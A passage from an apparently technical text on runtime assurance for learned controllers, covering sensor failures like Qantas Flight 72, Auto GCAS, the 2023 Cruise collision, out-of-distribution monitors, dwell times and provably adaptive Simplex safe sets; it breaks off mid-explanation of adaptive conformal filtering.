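False sensor data can also make a trusted safeguard cause an accident. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured.

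The A330 had no learned controller, but its flight control computers acted somewhat like a gate. They carried out the pilot's commands unless the aircraft seemed close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Three independent units supplied this angle, known as the angle of attack. The final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how one faulty unit was enough to cause the dive:

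1. The computers normally used the average of the first two units' values. If either of these differed greatly from the middle value of all three, the computers ignored the current data and used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
2. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took the average of the current values without first comparing them.
3. The first unit sent a false spike, which started the 1.2-second period, and another false spike was present when the period ended. The first unit then gave an angle of 50.6° and the second unit gave 2.3°, so the computers used an average of about 26°.
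4. Two protections against excessive angles responded together. They moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4° and 6° to push the nose down.

The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about 1.8 seconds. It had dropped about 150 feet by the time the captain could begin the recovery, and it lost 690 feet in all. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first.

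For most other measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which a single outlier can't distort. According to the ATSB, Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because the second and third sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle value wrong even when the left sensor is correct. The flaw came from a sensible attempt to handle this common-cause error.

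The faulty unit labelled the false angles as valid, and none of its self-tests could detect this kind of fault. Reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during the aircraft's development had missed the flaw in the computers. But the ATSB knew of no other dive of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours. Comparing redundant sensors is a good defence, and Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit would not affect it.

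The redesign protects against one bad unit, but two that fail alike can still outvote a good one. Airbus had considered this while developing the A330 and judged it extremely improbable. That is reasonable for independent faults, but sensors on the same aircraft fly through the same weather and can fail together. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes a Lufthansa flight on which two angle-of-attack sensors stuck within a minute of each other, at 4.2° and 4.6°. The system discarded the third because it disagreed with them, according to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*. Stall protection then activated during the climb, and the aircraft lost 4,000 feet.

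Maintenance and equipment can also cause sensors to fail together. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a flight near Perpignan on which two sensors froze because water from rinsing the aircraft three days earlier had entered them. On another A330, all the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during a climb, and the European aviation regulator, EASA (2012), suspected the conic plates fitted to them.

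### Errors in the model of the machine

A gate also needs a model of how the machine responds to commands. Errors in this model have much the same effect as errors in the state, and engineers cover them with margins in the same way. Earlier, a margin for brakes that deliver at least 80 percent of their nominal force reduced the safe set to v² ≤ 1.6d. If the brakes have worn down to 60 percent, the gate still allows a speed of almost 3.6 at 8 units from the wall. The car needs 10.7 units to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall at about 1.8.

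This is another common-cause failure, because one wrong figure for the brakes caused the gate to err and invalidated the proof that the fallback works. A margin that allowed for brakes at 60 percent would have prevented the crash, but it would have limited the car to a speed of 3.1 at that distance, even with perfect brakes.

Theorem 2 also applies here if brake strength counts as part of the state. Before braking, a car with good brakes and a car with worn ones may produce identical readings. A gentle test might reveal wear, but it may not show how the brakes perform at full force. A loop that keeps re-estimating brake strength during driving also changes its own gate, which raises separate problems.

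Small model errors grow as a simulation looks further ahead. If a car brakes with 0.1 less force than the model assumes, the predicted position is wrong by 0.05 units after one second and by 0.8 after four. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome also tends to choose actions for which the model is too optimistic, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions. If the planner compares 50 routes and the model makes random errors, the winning route has probably benefited from an error. Engineers who measure the model's error on typical routes will therefore underestimate its error on the chosen ones.

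Wang and colleagues also warn that shared data and internal representations can make a predictor and the component that evaluates its plans fail together. A gate that checks commands using the learned controller's own model of the world may accept an unsafe command for the same reason the controller proposed it.

### Monitoring an aircraft as it taxis

Two projects have built monitors for the same task, keeping an aircraft on the centreline as it taxis. In both, a neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the line, and this estimate guides the steering.

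The aerospace company Collins tried to make its monitors as different from the network as possible. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three that estimate the aircraft's position and one that checks the network's input:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation | Preferred source |
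| Conventional vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements | When both of the others are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To help the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

The system picks the position estimate with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft would stop. It then lets the aircraft continue, slows it, or halts it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which can avoid an unnecessary stop on the runway.

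For the demonstration, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the learned component. Cofer's slides don't report the number of runs or the rate of missed failures, so the demonstration shows that the monitors can catch such defects but not how reliably.

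The monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position, and either can supply the inertial monitor's starting point, so an error from one bad centreline detection could spread to the others. Glare or a dirty lens might also cause errors in both the vision monitor and the network. Still, GPS and inertial sensors measure something the network can't influence, which is the property a gate for an opaque controller needs most.

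Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because an airport's runways have known positions that a monitor can compare with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation. The same method doesn't work for avoiding pedestrians, because satellite navigation doesn't show where a pedestrian is about to step.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) used a flight simulator to map the conditions in which two existing networks performed well, then turned the results into 28 rules for a monitor. The rules cover matters such as the aircraft's speed, the brightness of the image and how often the system may switch between networks.

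The network's performance was satisfactory in the morning, improved around noon, and dropped after 2 pm. It had trained only on images from 9 am, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that made the system practically useless. One rule therefore allows operation only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. The rule is sturdy because the clock doesn't depend on the network, but it still permits half an hour of operation after the decline begins. It is also indirect, since shadows depend on the season and the runway's direction as well as the time.

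He and Schumann also placed simulated dirt on the camera lens. One network was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor switches to the second network when dirt appears in those areas. This is a good way to improve performance, but it relies on a map of how two fixed networks behave. If either network kept learning, the map would gradually become wrong.

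Some of He and Schumann's most important rules depend more directly on the network. One rule forbids an aircraft near the right edge of the runway from pointing further right for long, for example for more than ten seconds. But the monitor takes both the position and the direction from the network's output. If the network places the aircraft on the centreline while it is rolling towards the grass, the monitor detects no violation of this rule. Other rules use measurements from the navigation system, which He and Schumann do not treat as verified, but mainly for the starting position and the speed along the runway. An independent check of the sideways position throughout the run, like Collins's GPS monitor, would close this gap.

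### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor often has no independent measurement to compare with a network's answer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so monitors use substitutes such as changes in the input data. Many monitors therefore use out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input looks unlike the network's training data, on the theory that networks perform worse on such inputs.

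However, detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a network that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that was in its training data. Because that sign looks familiar, a detector that only compares inputs with the training data has no basis for raising an alarm.

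Dario and colleagues measured how much such detectors help. They trained a small network to find runways in synthetic images taken during landing, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of them by a fairly strict standard. They added three detectors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended range for landing, the second whether the image's brightness and similar properties were unusual, and the third whether the network's internal activity resembled its activity during correct detections. In this table, the first two columns are percentages of all the images, and the last column can be calculated from their results.

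| Detector | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal activity | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the detectors caught about half of the errors, but largely by rejecting 41 percent of the images. They removed 9.7 percentage points of error, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 8.2. The accepted answers were only slightly more reliable than they would have been without the detectors.

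The detectors did better on images the researchers deliberately corrupted, but not consistently. With medium or strong defocus blur, the image-properties detector caught every error because it rejected every image. With medium blur that imitates frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6 percent of images, and the detector missed most of those errors.

Dario and colleagues chose simple detectors to illustrate their method, and better ones would probably improve these figures. But they conclude that such monitors currently reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems. More sensitive thresholds would reject even more. *RAPT* (2026), which presents a detector that flags departures from normal motion in humanoid robots, describes the opposite problem, where stricter conditions for raising an alarm lead to later or missed detections. It also describes the detector as a monitor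 and not a formal safety guarantee, since it doesn't prove that the robot obeys any constraint.

Theorem 2 explains why no detector can fill the gap entirely. If two states produce the same familiar-looking image but need different decisions, a measure of familiarity can't tell them apart. Opaque adaptation makes detection harder, because what counts as familiar to a network changes as it learns.

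An alarm about unfamiliar input is still a good reason to slow down or call the fallback, as long as the absence of an alarm never relaxes the gate's ordinary test. Collins's confidence monitor comes close to breaking this condition because the system uses it to help the aircraft start moving again after a stop. This use is acceptable only if an independent position estimate also shows that the aircraft is safely on the runway.

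## When the fallback is too late or unsafe

The wall example has so far assumed that the fallback brakes the moment the gate calls it. A real system brakes later because it needs time to read its sensors, decide, hand over control and build up braking force. The learned controller may still be driving during that time, so the safe set has to allow for the worst it could do.

### What a delay costs

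Suppose the learned controller accelerates fully for t seconds before the brakes take hold. From speed v, the car covers vt + t²/2 in that time and reaches speed v + t. It then needs another (v + t)²/2 to stop. The total distance is

((v + t)² + 2vt + t²)/2,

which simplifies to v²/2 + 2vt + t². The first term is the ordinary braking distance, and the other two are the price of the delay.

| Delay in seconds | Distance needed at speed 3 | Highest safe speed at distance 8 |
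|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.11 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 31.5 | None |

With a three-second delay, even a car standing still 8 units from the wall is unsafe. It could accelerate to speed 3 over the first 4.5 units and would then need another 4.5 to stop, but only 3.5 would be left.

Delay is a serious problem for a MAPE-K loop that starts to analyse and plan only after an alarm. If the alarm goes off at the edge of the original safe set, where v² = 2d, any delay makes the fallback too late. Engineers have to move the alarm outwards by 2vt + t², where t is the longest time the loop could take, not the average. If the planner has no time limit, t has no upper bound and no alarm is early enough.

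What the car does during planning also matters. Suppose the car is 8 units from the wall at speed 3, and the planner needs one second. If the learned controller keeps control and accelerates, the car hits the wall at a speed of about 2.6. If a gate takes over at once and lets the car coast during planning, the car needs 7.5 units to stop and ends half a unit short of the wall. If the gate brakes first, the car needs only 4.5 units, however long planning takes. A slow planner is therefore acceptable if a fast gate already has a response prepared. Running the whole loop inside the control cycle also shortens the delay, but then every step has to finish on time in every cycle.

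### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a fallback that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, so it has very little time to act. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, which the system is meant to reduce.

The F-16 version always responds by rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). While the pilot flies, the system keeps predicting the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre, then ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, the system doesn't have to plan one after detecting the danger.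 Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and that pilots trusted this one because it matched their training.

The system must also not act too early, since fighter pilots fly low on purpose. Its developers therefore measured "time available", which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and increases the earlier the recovery starts. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. Based on these results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

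In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover, but the unconscious student could not respond. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS began its manoeuvre, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet a second, so even one second of planning after the alarm would have used up a large part of the remaining height.

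Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on what appears to be the same rescue, credited the system with saving four pilots by then. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* later credited it with preventing the crashes of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. These counts involve some judgment, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up without help. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes only one of the F-22 cases as completely confirmed, and in that case the aircraft was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended. The counts also leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they aren't a success rate.

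Still, the operators of these aircraft evidently think the system works. According to Popular Science, it is on every active F-22, nearly all of the US Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit it to its F-16s.

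This record is good evidence for a fixed manoeuvre with a short, predictable delay. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers because the primary controller in these aircraft is a trained pilot who tries to avoid the ground and rarely flies at the edge of the safe set.

### Why "do no harm" ranked above preventing collisions

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" as its first requirement, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, though they acknowledge that it seems backwards for a collision-avoidance system.

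Simple arithmetic supports the ranking. Nearly all flights would end safely without the system, so it has far more chances to cause a crash than to prevent one. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would crash into the ground without the system, and the system prevents all of those crashes. If it also causes a fatal crash once in 50,000 flights, it doubles the losses.

Pilots can also turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so, losing all of its protection. Designers of lift doors can accept many more false alarms, because reopening for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, while closing on someone can injure them.

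The requirements forbid an automatic recovery in several situations:

- during landing or aerial refuelling
- when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre
- when the angle of attack is excessively high
- when a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed

The last condition depends on integrity checks. Typical checks in such systems look for missing "heartbeat" signals, which components send regularly to show that they are running, and for readings outside a reasonable range. Without them, a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

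Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, or choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch helped pilots trust the system.

These exceptions are sensible with a pilot on board, because the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft when the system is inactive. With an opaque learned controller, they would violate the safety proof's assumption that the fallback is available from every state in the safe set. If the fallback doesn't work in slow flight, the gate has to prevent the controller from entering slow flight, or engineers have to prepare another fallback for those conditions. The controller must also have no access to the off switch.

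A manoeuvre that avoids one danger can create another. Pulling up to avoid a hill, for example, might put the aircraft in the path of another aircraft. The Air Force is therefore developing a system that combines ground and air collision avoidance and can choose a manoeuvre that deals with both. Hobbs and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, in which separate monitors each have their own fallback and the gate responds to the most critical threat first. With this design, the aircraft might enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the airspace boundary protects.

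### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, before stopping again.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In its recall filing, it told the US road-safety regulator that the collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed in place. Exponent, an engineering firm commissioned to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not track her after the impact.

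Pulling over was a fallback manoeuvre, but the car was not a Simplex system, so the accident is not evidence against the Simplex proof. The proof also covers only machines that start in the safe set, so it doesn't apply to a car that has already hit someone.

But the accident does show how a reasonable fallback can be dangerous in the wrong state. Pulling over after a minor scrape gets a damaged car out of traffic, but the same manoeuvre can kill a person underneath it. The safe choice between pulling over and staying put depended on whether someone was under the car, and the software had got that wrong.

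A rule in the spirit of "do no harm" would keep the car still after a collision unless it had evidence that moving was safe. Cruise's software update likewise made the cars stay put after a collision like this one. Under such a rule, some cars will block a lane unnecessarily, and a stationary car isn't always safe, for instance on a railway crossing.

### Handing control back

After a fallback has acted, a person or the system has to decide which controller takes over next. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and then return control as soon as possible, and reversionary controllers, which finish the task in place of the faulty controller. Auto GCAS is a recovery controller that returns control once the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. Other systems wait for a person to supervise a reset.

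Returning control too soon can cause chattering, rapid switching that wears out actuators and can make a machine unstable even if both controllers are stable on their own. For example, suppose a robot has two errors, p and q, that should both be zero. At each step, controller A changes them to p/2 + 2q and q/2, while controller B changes them to p/2 and q/2 + 2p. Either controller alone would eventually bring both errors to zero, but alternating between them at every step can make the errors grow.

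If the errors start at p = 0 and q = 1 and A stays in control, p rises to 2 and then both errors die away. B behaves the same way with p and q reversed. But if A and B take turns, the errors keep growing, from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). Each controller shrinks one error while temporarily enlarging the other, and the next controller takes over and amplifies the enlarged error before it has died away.

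Requiring each controller to keep control for a minimum period, known as a dwell time, prevents this. If A and B each keep control for ten steps, the larger error at the end of a turn is at most about 4 percent of the larger error at the start.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculated a dwell time for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement 2 metres wide. They trained one network properly and stopped training another early so that it would drive badly. The fallback was a conventional path follower that steered towards a point 1 metre ahead and drove at no more than half a metre per second.

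To find which states the fallback could recover from, the researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, about 1.2 million runs. From the starting states they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path and always settled back onto it within 12.45 seconds. They therefore made the fallback keep control for at least 12.45 seconds after each takeover.

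They also needed an allowance for the time between checks. The robot can move at most 0.05 metres in one control period, so they reduced the permitted deviation to 0.631 metres instead of predicting the effect of each command. This saves computing time, but the allowance covers only the distance the robot moves. The robot can also turn by up to 0.025 radians in the same period, and its heading affects whether the fallback can recover.

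They tested each controller in 30 simulated runs on a course with square corners. The table shows the largest deviation and the average speed.

| Controller | Largest deviation in metres | Average speed in metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
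| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |

Both networks broke the 1-metre limit on their own, and neither did with Simplex. But even with Simplex, the undertrained network came within 7 centimetres of the limit, well beyond the predicted 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which created situations that the random paths in their million simulations had not covered, although such corners are common on city pavements. The system stayed within the limit because the prediction had left a margin of about 30 centimetres.

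The learned controllers also contributed very little on this course. With Simplex, the fully trained network was barely faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path. The dwell time of 12.45 seconds probably explains much of this. The fallback can drive about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections were 7.5 or 10 metres long, so after a takeover at one corner the network got control back shortly before the next corner. On a smoothly curving course, the same network with Simplex was about 9 percent faster than the fallback and slightly more accurate.

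Jäger and colleagues suggest an average dwell time, which allows some quick switches as long as most are further apart. This would give the network more time in control but require stricter monitoring. A fixed dwell time, though, limits the number of takeovers without any prediction of what the controller will do, which is useful when the controller is opaque. With a dwell time of 12.45 seconds per takeover, there can be at most 289 an hour. This limit matters if every takeover carries a small risk that the fallback fails.

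### Racing cars with 25 milliseconds to decide

A delivery robot can take 12 seconds to settle, but a racing car surrounded by other cars cannot. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested Simplex on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Each car chose a command every 50 milliseconds, and the gate had 25 of those milliseconds to check it.

The gate used reachability analysis, which calculates every state a machine could reach, given limits on the errors in its model and sensors. It covered the car's possible positions over the next second with a series of rectangles, assuming the car held the proposed command. The rectangles always contained the true positions but could be larger than necessary. The gate classified the command as unsafe if any rectangle touched a wall, a cone or the predicted position of another car. It repeated the calculation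 while time allowed, halving the time step each time. Each repetition tightened the rectangles and could clear a command that the first pass had wrongly rejected.

They tested three controllers. One followed a fixed line around the track, one steered towards the widest gap, and one was a neural network that had learned from camera images to imitate the line follower. The fallback, which nobody had verified, was a cautious version of the gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped within half a metre of an obstacle. After a takeover, the original controller regained control after proposing safe commands for 30 periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds.

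In simulation, each controller drove five one-minute runs in each of 12 settings, which varied the speed, the number of cars and the presence of cones. Adding up their results gives these numbers of runs with collisions:

| Controller | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

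Simplex removed the line follower's collisions and most of the network's, but it made the gap follower collide more often. With Simplex, the gap follower crashed in all ten runs at the lowest speed, 0.5 metres per second, in the two settings with the fewest cars, and in no other runs. Without Simplex, it had no collisions in those two settings. Musau and colleagues do not explain why. The fallback may have slowed down or stopped in front of another car that was still moving at 0.5 metres per second. The exact figures are uncertain with only five runs in each setting, but a change from no collisions to ten in ten runs is hard to dismiss as chance.

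The gate also checked only whether the proposed command would cause a collision within one second, not whether the fallback could still prevent one after that. In the wall example, suppose a car coasts towards the wall at speed 3. A gate of this kind passes the command until the wall is 3 units away. The fallback then needs 4.5 units to stop, so the car hits the wall at a speed of about 1.7. If the gate checked 1.5 seconds ahead, it would intervene at 4.5 units, leaving the fallback just enough room to stop.

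Musau and colleagues likewise eliminated all collisions in later experiments by looking much further ahead, which put the fallback in control far more often. They acknowledge that their reachability calculation has provable guarantees but the system as a whole does not, because they verified neither the fallback nor the switching logic.

On the small computer the real cars carried, the check took about 10 milliseconds to compute on average and exceeded its allotted 25 milliseconds in at most 0.03 percent of cases. The longest times averaged 31.6 milliseconds at the higher of the two speeds tested. The software ran on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee that a task will finish by a deadline, so the longest delays observed may be shorter than the longest possible delay, which the delay formula requires.

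They also measured how uncertainty about the car's dynamics affected the neural network's share of the driving. The percentages here are the share of time the fallback was in control.

| Uncertainty in the car's parameters | Fallback's share, exact position known | Fallback's share, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 23% |
| 20% | 37% | 42% |
| 30% | 55% | 58% |
| 40% | 63% | 82% |
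| 45% | 62% | 98% |

As uncertainty increases, the rectangles grow and more of them touch a wall. At 45 percent uncertainty and with an estimated position, the network hardly drove at all. Setting a realistic uncertainty for a poorly understood machine can therefore leave the fallback in control nearly all the time, so the fallback has to be good enough to operate the machine for that long.

### When to leave runtime assurance out

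Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is "not a panacea". It adds cost and complexity, gives the system more parts that can fail, and may increase the testing that certification requires. It can also give attackers another way to compromise the system.

They advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could meet the requirements, or when engineers can adequately test or exhaustively verify the primary controller. It may also add needless complexity if a failure would threaten neither safety nor the mission. They consider it appropriate for a critical system that only a complex or neural-network controller can run, when that controller cannot be certified by ordinary means.

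By this standard, the delivery robot didn't need a learned controller on the course with square corners, because the fallback alone was almost as fast and kept closer to the path.

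## When the supervising loop itself learns

The proof by induction assumes that the gate and the fallback stay as the engineers verified them, but a MAPE-K loop is designed to collect knowledge while it runs and use it to change its later decisions.

Suppose the car's supervising loop keeps re-estimating the braking force. After a week of light braking on dry roads, it estimates that the brakes deliver 110 percent of their nominal force, and it widens the safe set from v² ≤ 2d to v² ≤ 2.2d. The original safety proof is still correct for the old set, but it doesn't cover the new one. At 8 units from the wall, the gate now allows a speed of almost 4.2. If the brakes are really at nominal strength, the car needs 8.8 units to stop from that speed and hits the wall at a speed of about 1.3.

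Changes in the learned controller don't cause this problem, because the proof never relied on the controller. Changes in the supervisor do.

### Tightening, proved changes and estimated changes

The danger of a change depends on whether it lets more commands through and, if so, on what justifies them:

- Tightening only removes commands from the permitted set.
- A proved change may add commands, but only after a proof that the enlarged gate and its fallback are still safe.
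- An estimated change adds commands because recent data suggest that they are safe.

Tightening is harmless to a sound gate as long as the fallback stays available, but the loop can easily remove the fallback by accident. Suppose the loop learns that passengers dislike hard braking and forbids braking at more than half strength. This rule removes the fallback, even though it looks cautious because it permits fewer commands. At distance 8 and speed 3.5, which the gate classifies as safe, the car needs 12.25 units to stop at half strength, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 2.1. A safe version would restrict only the learned controller's commands.

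The supervising loop can remove restrictions it has added, because the engineers verified the original set of permitted actions. If it could only add restrictions, it would eventually block every action. It needs a new proof before it can permit anything outside the original set.

### Proving a change before using it

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a Simplex system that enlarges its safe set and rewrites its fallback during operation, with a proof for each change. The designer supplies a model of the plant, a model of the fallback and the safety rules. Software calculates every state that the fallback can reach from chosen starting states. If the calculation stops finding new states and none of the states breaks a rule, they form the first safe set.

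This set is usually smaller than it needs to be. When the learned controller proposes a command that leads outside it, the system works through these steps:

1. It tries to extend the set. It takes the states that the command would lead to, adds a small region around them, and calculates what the fallback would do from there. If every path obeys the rules and either enters the safe set or returns to states already covered, all these states join the set and the command passes.
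2. If that fails, it tries to repair the fallback. It searches for a patch, which is a short sequence of commands that leads back to the safe set, and adds the patch to the fallback once it has proved that the sequence works.
3. If it finds no patch, the fallback takes over.

In their small example, a quantity x rises by 2 or falls by 1 in each cycle and must stay between −3 and 8. The fallback sets the direction to down when x is between 0 and 5 and to up when x is at or just below 0. Otherwise it leaves the direction alone. The first safe set runs from −1 to 2.

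The controller, which tries to maximize x, proposes to go from 2 to 4. The fallback would bring x back down from 4, so the system extends the safe set to include 4. The controller then proposes 6. The fallback would let x rise from 6 to 8 and then 10, so this extension fails. The patch "fall, fall" brings x from 6 back to 4, and one more patch extends the safe set to the limit of 8.

The enlarged set and the patched fallback have to take effect together, because a gate that used the new set with the old fallback would permit x = 6 and then rely on a controller that drives x to 10.

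Maderbacher and colleagues prove that extending or repairing a safe set keeps it safe, whatever the advanced controller is. An opaque learned controller can therefore influence which states the system examines, but it can't make the system accept an unsafe one. The method also handles deadlines, which an ordinary safe set doesn't express directly. In a test with two connected water tanks, the level in one tank could drop below 0.12 metres only if it rose back above 0.3 metres within 30 time units.

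The guarantee depends on the plant model, and enlarging the safe set makes errors in that model more dangerous. A car that starts with the cautious set v² ≤ d can stop even if the brakes deliver only half their nominal force. If the system assumes perfect brakes and extends the set in steps to v² ≤ 2d, every extension is correct according to the model, but afterwards any loss of braking force can cause a crash. The margin that made the first set inefficient also protected against errors in the model. The software that calculates the proofs must also be trusted, because a bug in it can defeat the gate.

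For their main experiment, Maderbacher and colleagues simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car had to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within 2 time units of touching them. The fallback steered the car to the centre line and stopped it. The first lap needed many proofs, and later laps settled at about 40 each, mostly because the car never began a lap in exactly the same position.

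The size of the region around each new state affected the number of extensions and fallback takeovers. Over 7.5 laps with no initial safe set, the smallest regions led to 2,945 extensions and 123 takeovers. Regions four times as wide led to 803 extensions but 268 takeovers, because proofs about larger regions fail more often.

Computing the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, each extension took less than a second, and the ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. A second is a long time for a moving car, so on slower hardware the fallback would have to drive until the proof was ready. Ten laps with repair took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, and the researchers recommend doing the repair in a simulator before deployment.

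The simulated car was also easy to protect. It could change speed instantly, so the fallback could stop it with no braking distance, which is the whole difficulty in the wall example. Its heading could take only 36 values. The experiment is good evidence that a gate can be expanded by proof while treating the controller as a black box, but on a real car the hard part would be getting a plant model accurate enough for such proofs.

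### Moving the threshold with observed errors

Sometimes nobody can write down such a model, for example when a robot steers by camera images. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a neural network as the gate instead. For each image and proposed command, the network estimates a safety value, which should be positive if the robot can still avoid trouble afterwards. The fallback is a policy that picks the command with the highest estimated value. Such gates usually switch to the fallback when the value drops below a fixed threshold.

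A fixed threshold is risky because the network makes larger errors in unfamiliar situations. The researchers' method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering or ACoFi, subtracts a margin from each estimate and adjusts the margin after every step. When the next image arrives, ACoFi calculates what the previous estimate should have been and records by how much it was too high. The margin is a value that all but a fraction a of the recorded overestimates stayed within. If the latest overestimate exceeded the margin, that step counts as a miss. The fraction then changes by the rule

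new a = a + λ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 or 0, α is the miss rate the designer will tolerate, and λ sets the speed of adjustment.

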